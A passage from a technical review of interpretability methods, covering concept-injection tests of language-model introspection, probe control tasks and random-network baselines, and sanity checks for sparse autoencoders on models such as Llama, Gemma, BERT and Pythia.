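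In the second task, the researchers inject the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and ask which injection is stronger. They then swap the strengths, so that a preference for the first or second sentence cancels out. Accuracy reached 83% at layer 3 for strengths 3 and 7, compared with 50% by chance.

Both abilities disappeared when the injection came later in the network. Localisation fell to chance or below from layer 11 on, and the strength comparison averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30. Hahami and colleagues think later injections leave too few layers for the model to turn the disturbance into an answer. In a version with five sentences, they injected at layer 2 and examined the attention heads. All 32 heads at layer 3 attended more to the altered sentence, but the answer read from intermediate layers improved only gradually, from 28% correct at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20.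 General attention to unusual activations could explain this result without a special mechanism for introspection.

Another limitation is that the localisation prompt makes the model begin its answer by stating that it detects an injected thought, so the 88% measures whether the model can find a disturbance it has been told exists.

### Whether the best results survive correction

The 88% is the best result from 77 settings, which combine 11 layers with 7 strengths. Hahami and colleagues ran 50 trials per setting, each with ten predictions. The ten predictions in a trial are not independent because they share the same sentences and vector. For example, a model unaffected by the injection would give the same answer all ten times and always score exactly 10%.

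A strict way to allow for this is to treat each trial as a single right-or-wrong guess. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, the p-value for 44 right out of 50 is about 10⁻³⁷, and a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by 77, makes no practical difference. The trials also reuse ten concept vectors. If each vector counted as only one guess and 8 of 10 were right, the p-value would be about 0.0000004, or 0.00003 after the same correction, so the localisation result would still be significant.

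The evidence from the strength comparison is weaker. Its best result is the best of 60 settings, each with 30 trials. If the trials are independent, 25 right out of 30 has a p-value of 0.00016, or about 0.01 after correcting for the 60 settings. If only the ten vectors count as independent, 8 right out of 10 has a p-value of 0.055 before any correction. This calculation is probably too strict, and accuracy rose with the gap between the two strengths, as it should if the model responds to strength. But the conclusion depends on how similar the results are across trials with the same vector.

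Even after correction, the result at the best setting may not be typical of the other settings. In a follow-up with 1,000 vectors, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports averages over the whole grid as well as results at the best settings. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 100% on both tasks at its best settings. Across the grid, it averaged 16.8% on localisation, where chance is 10%, and 44.1% on the strength comparison, below the 50% expected by chance, so at some settings the model may tend to pick the weaker injection.

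*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test that chose the layer and strength on separate calibration data, so the search for them could not inflate the result. The test also added "none" to the ten possible positions, so the model could answer that nothing had been injected. Llama-3.1-8B found the right position in 71.6% of injected trials when the positions were labelled 0 to 9 in order, and in 35.7% when the digits were shuffled. Random vectors of the same size gave results below the 10% chance level.

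The score for injected trials is incomplete without the results from trials that had no injection. With shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection, and in the rest it reported a change that had not occurred. With the letters A to J in order, it answered "none" in 97% of the trials without an injection and found the right position in 46% of the injected ones. Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had done well in calibration, so these rates would probably be lower for randomly chosen concepts.

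### Evidence for detection in larger models

Macar and colleagues argue that detection is real in larger open models. They tested Google's Gemma-3-27B on 500 concepts, injecting at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4 because the model most often both reported an injection and named the concept at this setting. The model detected about 39% of injections. It had no false positives with the original prompt, a prompt that offered another topic to talk about, or a prompt that urged caution. Qwen3-235B had a higher detection rate and also no false positives with these prompts. Both models had more false positives and fewer detections with two other prompts, one that hinted at what an injection might feel like and one that did not mention injections.

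The detection rate alone is not enough to show that a model notices injected concepts. The base version of Gemma, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, reported about 40% of injections, much like the assistant version. But it also reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, so its detection rate minus its false-positive rate was zero or slightly negative.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction that makes the model answer "yes". They split the concepts into those the model detected often and those it detected rarely, and calculated the direction that separated the two groups. Giving often-detected concepts the other group's values along this direction reduced their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping their original values along the direction and swapping everything else reduced it to 44.4%, so the direction accounts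 for only part of the effect.

A second test examined whether detection depended on a single direction. If it did, a vector and its exact opposite could not both cause detection. The researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected both the result and its opposite. For pairs of often-detected concepts, both led to detection in 23.3% of cases.

They then traced a possible mechanism. Some features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, normally promote the answer "no". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers removed the top gates' response to the injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the features that most promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference.

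This evidence rules out a simple push along one direction, but not a more complicated bias toward "yes". Any unusual activation might suppress a gate that promotes "no" for every question, and many of the gate features do respond to negative answers in ordinary text. To test for this bias, researchers need to inject the same vectors before unrelated questions in the same model.

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, which also accepts images, whether it noticed an injected concept. They showed it a plain grey image and injected concepts at layer 37. The model detected and correctly named 34.7% of 150 concepts, and it reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. The injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions, although the study counted answers, not logits.

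The researchers chose the layer and strength from 35 settings using 50 of the concepts. The success rate was 38% for those 50 and 33% for the 100 held-out concepts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. To measure how often steering alone makes a model name the concept, they applied the same injection and asked the model for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. The table shows the five models that followed this instruction.

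| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the exact word | Names the exact word under steering alone | Net effect on naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | +28.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | −20.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | −5.4 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | −1.3 points |

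Qwen3-VL-8B reported the most injections and had no false positives, but it named the concept less often than expected from steering alone. Only Gemma named the concept more often than expected from steering alone.

### Harder control conditions

A bias could affect only questions that resemble the detection question, so unrelated factual questions might not reveal it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the wording about injected thoughts but asked about things that had not happened. At many layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in another model as often as in itself, so its apparent detection at those layers may reflect a bias specific to the prompt.

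At layer 30 and strength 6, the model reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers. It also answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate at that setting, so an effect remained, but it was smaller than the comparison with uninjected trials suggests. The researchers had picked layers where reports about another model were rare, which makes that control look favourable, but they had not used the hands and cow questions to choose the layers.

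Qwen had only 30 control trials without injection, and Llama had only 50. None produced a false positive, but if the true false-positive rate were nearly 10%, 30 trials would still produce none about 5% of the time.

In an ordinary injection experiment, the trials with an injection are also the only ones in which the model's activations are unusual. For *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added uninjected trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, without anyone editing its activations directly. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers conclude that the models may be detecting that something is odd, and not specifically that someone has changed their activations.

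Slightly rewording the prompt can also bring back false positives. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues paraphrased their prompt and showed Gemma pictures of ordinary objects without injecting anything, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures, usually an association such as "loyalty" for a dog. A false-positive rate of zero therefore applies only to the prompt and control trials used to measure it.

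### Which findings conflict

The results for Claude and Llama-3.1-8B do not contradict each other. The models differ greatly in size, and Lindsey counted answers while Hahami and colleagues measured logits. Hahami and colleagues suggest that detection may appear only in larger models. Lederman and Mahowald's logit results fit this explanation, but Godet found that the bias can also dominate in a model with 22 billion parameters.

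Two findings about Llama-3.1-8B seem to conflict more directly. Its yes-or-no answers show no net detection, but it can often locate an injection, and with ordered letters it rarely reports one that is not there. Both can be true if the injection affects the answer to one question but not the other. The near-zero net effect therefore shows that the yes-or-no question is a poor test for this model, not that its answers are never sensitive to injections.

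Researchers disagree about why models name the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an anomaly without access to its content and name the right concept only because steering makes the word more likely. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Gemma's 28-point net effect is evidence against their explanation as a general rule, because the same steering rarely produced the word when the prompt did not mention injected thoughts. However, the two prompts also differ in other ways, and a request for the first word that comes to mind may favour stock answers. Running both prompts on the same models would help settle the question.

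Zou and colleagues disagree with Singh and colleagues partly about the definition of introspection, which more injection trials would not settle. Singh and colleagues require evidence that the model represents its own internal states, and noticing an anomaly would not provide it. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and is more than a direct translation of that change into words.

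For Claude, the missing measurement is a comparison of the logit shift on the detection question with the shift on matched control questions. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot make this comparison because they have no access to the model's activations.

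## Probes compared with control tasks and untrained networks

Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, so a probe cannot push the model toward an answer as an injected vector can. But a probe's high accuracy can still have more than one explanation. Suppose a probe labels 97% of the words in new sentences with the right part of speech, such as noun or verb. The model may have computed each word's role from the rest of the sentence. But if the activations identify the word at each position, the probe can learn the task on its own by memorising, for example, that "dog" is a noun. The information may also already be in the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. In that case, the probe could score well even if the layers contributed nothing.

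### Random labels for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, an early language model with two main layers. They created a "control task" by drawing one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each distinct word and assigning it to every occurrence, so "dog" might be an adverb throughout. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag from the training data. For words that did not appear in the training data, its predictions can be right only by chance.

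Hewitt and Liang then defined a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows the results for ELMo's first layer. For each tag, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine them in more complicated ways.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
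| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns the random tags almost as well. Its 97.3% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer made memorising harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, did not reliably help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids this tuning by scoring a probe on how compactly the labels can be encoded with its help, so memorising a separate tag for every word counts against it.

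The control task measures how much a probe can memorise when memorising is the only way to predict the labels. The probe may memorise less when it is trained on the real tags, so a selectivity of 26 points does not mean that grammatical information in ELMo's representations accounts for 26 points of the accuracy.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps the probe predict both the real tags and the random ones. Their probe of an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings as input reached 96.3% accuracy, close to the result for the trained second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6 points.

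*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports using controls but criticises the design of the control task. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible program for the control task memorises each word's tag, so the task does not test whether a probe could learn a rule that depends on context.

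Researchers can design a control task to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that only position still helps predict the label. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

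### The same probe on random networks

A control task tests the probe, while training the same probe on an untrained network can show how much information comes from the input. The second comparison is older than control tasks. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) found that an untrained network did very well on tests of sentence properties, and *No Training Required* (2019) found that random encoders did best when a task mainly required picking up certain words.

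The gap between trained and untrained networks depends on how much labelled data the probe is trained on. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that an untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one at part-of-speech tagging when the probe had all the labelled data. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. They suggest this is because a probe with enough data can memorise combinations of neighbouring words. In support, they found that probes could identify neighbouring words better from the untrained network's activations than from those of any trained network.

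*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which takes its name from the brain-scan study, turns this comparison into a significance test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights and repeats the whole procedure on each one, including recording activations, training a new probe and scoring it on held-out data. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

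The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equivalent to one more random draw, equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. With B = 20 random networks, it would rank first by chance with probability 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the value the formula gives. So 20 random networks are enough for significance at the 0.05 level, but only if the trained network beats all of them.

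Without the added 1, the p-value would be zero if the trained network ranked first and 1/20, or 0.05, if it ranked second. A network that had gained nothing from training would rank in the top two about 9.5% of the time, so a test at the 0.05 level would produce almost twice as many false positives as it should. With the 1 included, the test is valid for any number of random networks. Using more of them allows smaller p-values, with a minimum of about 0.0099 for 100 networks. The random copies need no training, so most of the computation goes into running them and fitting the probes.

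### Sentiment and parts of speech in BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks for each. Two of the tasks use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

In the sentiment experiment, linear probes predict whether a film review is positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on the trained model do much better than guessing at every layer, but the test does not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. A probe on a random network can rely on wording, for instance by learning that "awful" usually appears in negative reviews.

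Beating chance in this experiment is not evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment. Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment, since the trained model's advantage over the random networks grows in the later layers and might be significant in a larger sample.

The part-of-speech experiment uses 500 sentences and a separate activation for each token. Accuracy is highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only these layers score significantly above the random networks. Even in these layers, the effect is much smaller than when the baseline is always guessing the most common tag. According to the paper, this doesn't mean that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, because much of it is already available in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

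The result also does not establish that the middle layers differ from the others, which would require comparing the layers directly. Searching across BERT's 12 layers also requires correcting for multiple comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would require at least 239 random networks instead of 100. Comparing only each network's best layer, as in a permutation test on the maximum, would avoid this correction.

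### Place coordinates and the map of the world

The third experiment re-examines a well-known claim from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average location, and a negative value means they are worse. The probes reached 0.88 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results, and similar ones for dates, as evidence that language models learn "basic ingredients of a world model".

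*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the place experiment on pythia-160m, a much smaller model. This time, the random networks keep the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them are random. A probe on the embeddings alone reaches an R² of about 0.45, which falls to about 0.38 after the names pass through random layers. The trained model does slightly better than the random networks, and the difference is significant in its final layers, where it is about 25 times the typical variation between random networks. This multiple is large because the random networks all score nearly the same.

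To show that its layers added spatial information, the trained model has to beat 0.45, the score of the embeddings alone. Beating the random networks, which score 0.38, is not enough, because layers that passed the embeddings on unchanged would do that too.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with Llama-2-7B and compared the model's activations with its embeddings and with GloVe word vectors. GloVe assigns each word one set of numbers, the same in every context, that reflects which other words tend to appear near it.

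| Source of the probe's input | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| True country only | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 / 0 |

Subtracting the embeddings' score leaves a net effect of 0.35 for latitude and 0.28 for longitude. Word associations can explain much of the rest of the score, because names from the same region often appear near similar words. Barenholtz found, for example, that places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising".

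Even 0.88 is weak evidence for a map, because a program given only each place's country scores higher than Llama by predicting that country's average coordinates (last row of the table). Gurnee and Tegmark had already raised the possibility that a model has a separate direction for each country and the probe learns where each country is from its training labels, in which case the map would be in the probe instead of the model.

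Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model itself had learned spatial features by leaving one country at a time out of the probes' training data. For each place, they calculated the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.071 when the country was in the probes' training data and 0.164 when it was not. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features.

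Barenholtz ran a harder test by leaving whole continents out of the probes' training data. No probe succeeded. R² for Llama-2-7B fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The models did better on the year historical figures died. When the probe had to predict a period missing from its training data, Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.19, whereas GloVe had −0.11.

Barenholtz also found that Llama-2-7B's activations contain information about a place's location beyond its country. He removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on what remained. Within countries, its predictions correlated with latitude at 0.55 and longitude at 0.53, both higher than for the original probe. When he also removed what the activations shared with GloVe word vectors, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, so the activations hold some detail about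 location that neither the country nor the word vectors supply.

Even so, much of the original accuracy does not require a language model to process the name. Barenholtz tested fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, each trained on the words around links to its article. On the places they covered, the vectors gave an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama. Their typical error was much larger, about 2,450 km against 760 km. The comparison also favours the vectors in one respect, because each belongs to a known place, whereas Llama has to identify the place from its name.

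These results support the claim that training gives Llama-2-7B considerably more information about location than its embeddings contain, mostly about which country a place is in. They do not prove that the model uses a map of the world with a common coordinate system, because probes trained on some continents fail on the others.

### A random network is not empty

One objection to these comparisons is that a random network passes on much of its input, which makes it a poor model of "no information". A trained network could represent a property well and still fail to beat it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and treats the gap between the two networks as a measure of what training added. If the claim is only that a probe can read sentiment from BERT's activations, chance remains the right comparison.

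The gap in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks can also understate what training added. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show mathematically that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a large enough set of random features. They also simulate a network whose input is a complicated transformation of two hidden numbers. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly from either a trained or a random network.

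The networks still differed greatly in how they represented the numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the probe to measure how much of the variation in the activations the two numbers explained. In a random network with 1,024 units, they explained about 20%. In a trained network of the same size, with a penalty on large weights, they explained 99%. Training had reorganised the activations around the two numbers, but probe accuracy did not reveal this because it was near its maximum for both networks. The simulation is much simpler than language, so it does not show how often this happens in language models.

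A task that random networks cannot solve avoids this ceiling. Additional baselines can show what information a probe is using. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether models represent who wrote a text, compares its probes with four baselines. Three are classifiers that use only short character sequences, short word sequences, or statistics such as text length and punctuation. The fourth uses the average input embedding. A probe that beats all four is using information that these simple summaries of the text do not provide.

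### Results from larger models

BERT and pythia-160m are small, old models. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the models in Lederman and Mahowald's injection experiments, is about 2,500 times the size of pythia-160m. Studies of larger models report controls, but some are too weak to address the problem.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probes models of up to 32 billion parameters to classify the evidence available for answering a question into three types. Accuracy is between 69% and 91%, and falls to 33%, which is chance for three types, when the labels are randomly shuffled. This rules out some evaluation errors, but almost any probe would fall to chance because shuffling, like Robbani's relabelling, also breaks the labels' link to the wording. Hewitt and Liang's random labels are a more demanding test because each word keeps the same label, so a probe can memorise them.

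*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It probes a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts will derail the model's responses. From layer 16 onward, the probe beats all 200 runs with shuffled labels (p = 1/201, or about 0.005). But the same kind of probe reaches 72% when trained on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that never produced those responses. This is apparently because the prompts that derail the large model are more ambiguous, and the small model also represents that ambiguity.

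At layer 20, the large model's probe beats every shuffled run, but its score of 74% is only 2 points above the small model's. At its best layer, it scores about 87%, an advantage of roughly 14 points over the small model. This advantage may not be specific to the derailed responses, because a larger model could represent the ambiguity of the prompts in more detail.

Some probes perform far better on a trained network than on one with random weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights. A gap this large is unlikely to depend on which random weights the researchers drew, although a single random copy cannot give a Monte Carlo p-value below 0.5.

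The random network probably fails here because the truth of these statements depends on how the words combine, unlike the sentiment of a film review. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports this explanation. Classifiers trained only on the wording of several published sets of true and false statements scored close to chance on most of the sets.

The same study also tested truth probes on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. After training on comparisons between numbers, published probes for models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters both classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations correctly, compared with 49% for the wording classifier. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe got 7% right and the 70-billion-parameter model's got 55%. The wording classifier got every statement wrong, presumably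 because a high first number is a sign of a true statement in one set and a false statement in the other. The smaller model's probe failed in almost the same way, so a probe that transfers well to translations may rely on cues other than truth when it classifies comparisons.

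## Learned feature dictionaries compared with randomised ones

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels, and nobody has a list of the language model's true features to check its dictionary against. Researchers therefore rely on indirect scores. To interpret a high score, they can compare it with the score of an SAE trained on a random language model, or of an SAE that is partly random.

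### How researchers train an SAE

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, the encoder calculates a strength z for each feature, and the decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activation:

z = f(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

The encoder weights W determine which activations a feature responds to, and the function f sets weak responses to zero. Each feature also has a direction d in the decoder, which it adds to the rebuilt activation in proportion to its strength. The constants b and c are learned too. In the standard design, training minimises

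(squared difference between x and rebuilt x) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The second part penalises using many features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Other designs replace the penalty with a rule. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. None of these designs rewards a feature for matching a concept a person would recognise.

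### Four common scores

Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds activations, on the same scale as R² for the place probes.

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe a feature from the texts that activate it most. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and these predictions are scored for accuracy. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, points out that this score depends on both the quality of the description and the interpretability of the feature.

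Researchers use sparse probing to find single features that match a concept. They pick the feature whose average strength differs most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and train a probe on that feature alone.

Causal editing tests whether changing features changes the right thing in the model's output. In the RAVEL benchmark, researchers take the activation for "Paris", replace some of its feature strengths with those for "Tokyo", and put the rebuilt activation back into the model. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave the other attributes intact.

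### Where the check comes from

Research on image classifiers popularised the practice of comparing an explanation method's output on a trained network with its output on a random one. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that such a map should change if the classifier loses what it has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back to the input.

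The maps from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, barely changed even when the whole network was random. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced very similar pictures. Plain gradient maps, which show how much the classifier's score responds to each pixel, did change, and so did ordinary GradCAM maps. For some other methods, the result depended on how similarity was measured. The outline of a bird stayed visible in integrated-gradients maps after several steps of randomisation, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost immediately.

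*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity check also depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop passed as well as plain gradients did. A method can therefore fail the check because the images do little to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

### SAEs trained on random language models

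Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on several versions of each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
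| Step-0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained values | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained values |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained values |
| Control | Fresh noise every time a token appears | Trained |

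In the control, "dog" has a different embedding each time it occurs, so the SAE has no consistent information about words to learn from. The three random versions still provide this information, because a random network gives a token the same embedding every time.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features. A large Llama model described each feature and then judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that had activated it. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively low. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on explained variance and other measures of reconstruction.

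One common metric measures how much worse a model predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. It could not be used for this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly with either the original or the reconstructed activations.

Token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activity is spread across tokens, did separate the trained and random versions. It is zero for a feature active only on "Fest" and 3 bits for one equally active on eight tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

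Heap and colleagues argue that standard scores don't measure a feature's "abstractness", or how far it goes beyond particular tokens to a more complex idea. They describe entropy as only an indirect measure of abstractness. The control's features also had high entropy, because they responded to unrelated tokens. The trained model differed in that some of its features had both high entropy and high interpretability scores.

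Two features from Pythia-6.9B illustrate the difference between the trained and randomised models. A feature from layer 8 of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development. A feature from a randomised version responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the model that wrote the descriptions labelled it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. An abstract description therefore does not guarantee that the feature is abstract.

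Random networks may produce such features because text is already sparse, in the sense that any one word is rare. If an embedding is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights R gives (RD)z. This changes the directions, but the same few strengths in z still describe the activation, so an SAE can find them. In simulations, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks make their inputs sparser. They leave open which explanation matters more.

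### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data.

When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, even though its explained variance was about 0.67. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, also recovered almost none.

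In a more realistic version, some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. The most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all occurrences in this experiment, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data while missing most of the directions.

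### SAEs with parts frozen at random

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The Frozen Decoder baseline keeps the feature directions at their random starting values and trains the encoder. The Frozen Encoder baseline keeps the encoder weights random, so chance determines what each feature responds to, and trains the activation thresholds and the decoder.

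The Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline trains both the encoder and the decoder, but keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The researchers chose this limit because an ordinary SAE had already reached most of its final explained variance while the majority of its directions were still near their starting values.

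The table gives average results over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The last row gives the score that guessing or doing nothing would get.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
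| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| No information or no edit | 0 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline score for sparse probing comes from the Frozen Decoder and the one for causal editing from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so no single baseline achieved both. Taking the best of several baselines for each metric favours the baselines.

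Comparing the scores with the baselines in the last row of the table also changes how close they look. On sparse probing, the trained SAE beats guessing by 0.22 and the Frozen Decoder beats it by 0.19. On causal editing, the trained SAE beats doing nothing by 0.22, but the Frozen Decoder beats it by only about 0.05. In layer 19 of the same model, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51 on causal editing, so the metric could barely distinguish it from any baseline.

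The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong as a general statement. The researchers ran 30 comparisons per metric, covering two SAE designs, three layers in two models, and five frozen versions. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing, far more than the one or two expected by chance. The remaining comparisons don't show that trained and frozen SAEs perform equally well, because each used only three runs per SAE.

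The baselines show that an SAE can score well for reasons that have little to do with what it has learned. For almost any concept, some of the tens of thousands of random directions will correlate with it. This correlation would persist on new texts, so testing the chosen feature on held-out data would not reveal the problem.

### What each comparison rules out

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE in full. If an SAE scores clearly higher on the trained model than on the randomised one, its score cannot come only from patterns in the text, the network's architecture and the SAE's ability to fit them. Like probing a randomised network, this comparison tests what the language model's training contributed.

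Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but froze part of the SAE at random values. Comparing this SAE with a fully trained one tests what learning the frozen part contributes. If the fully trained SAE scores clearly higher, its score cannot come only from a large random dictionary and the parts that are trained in both.

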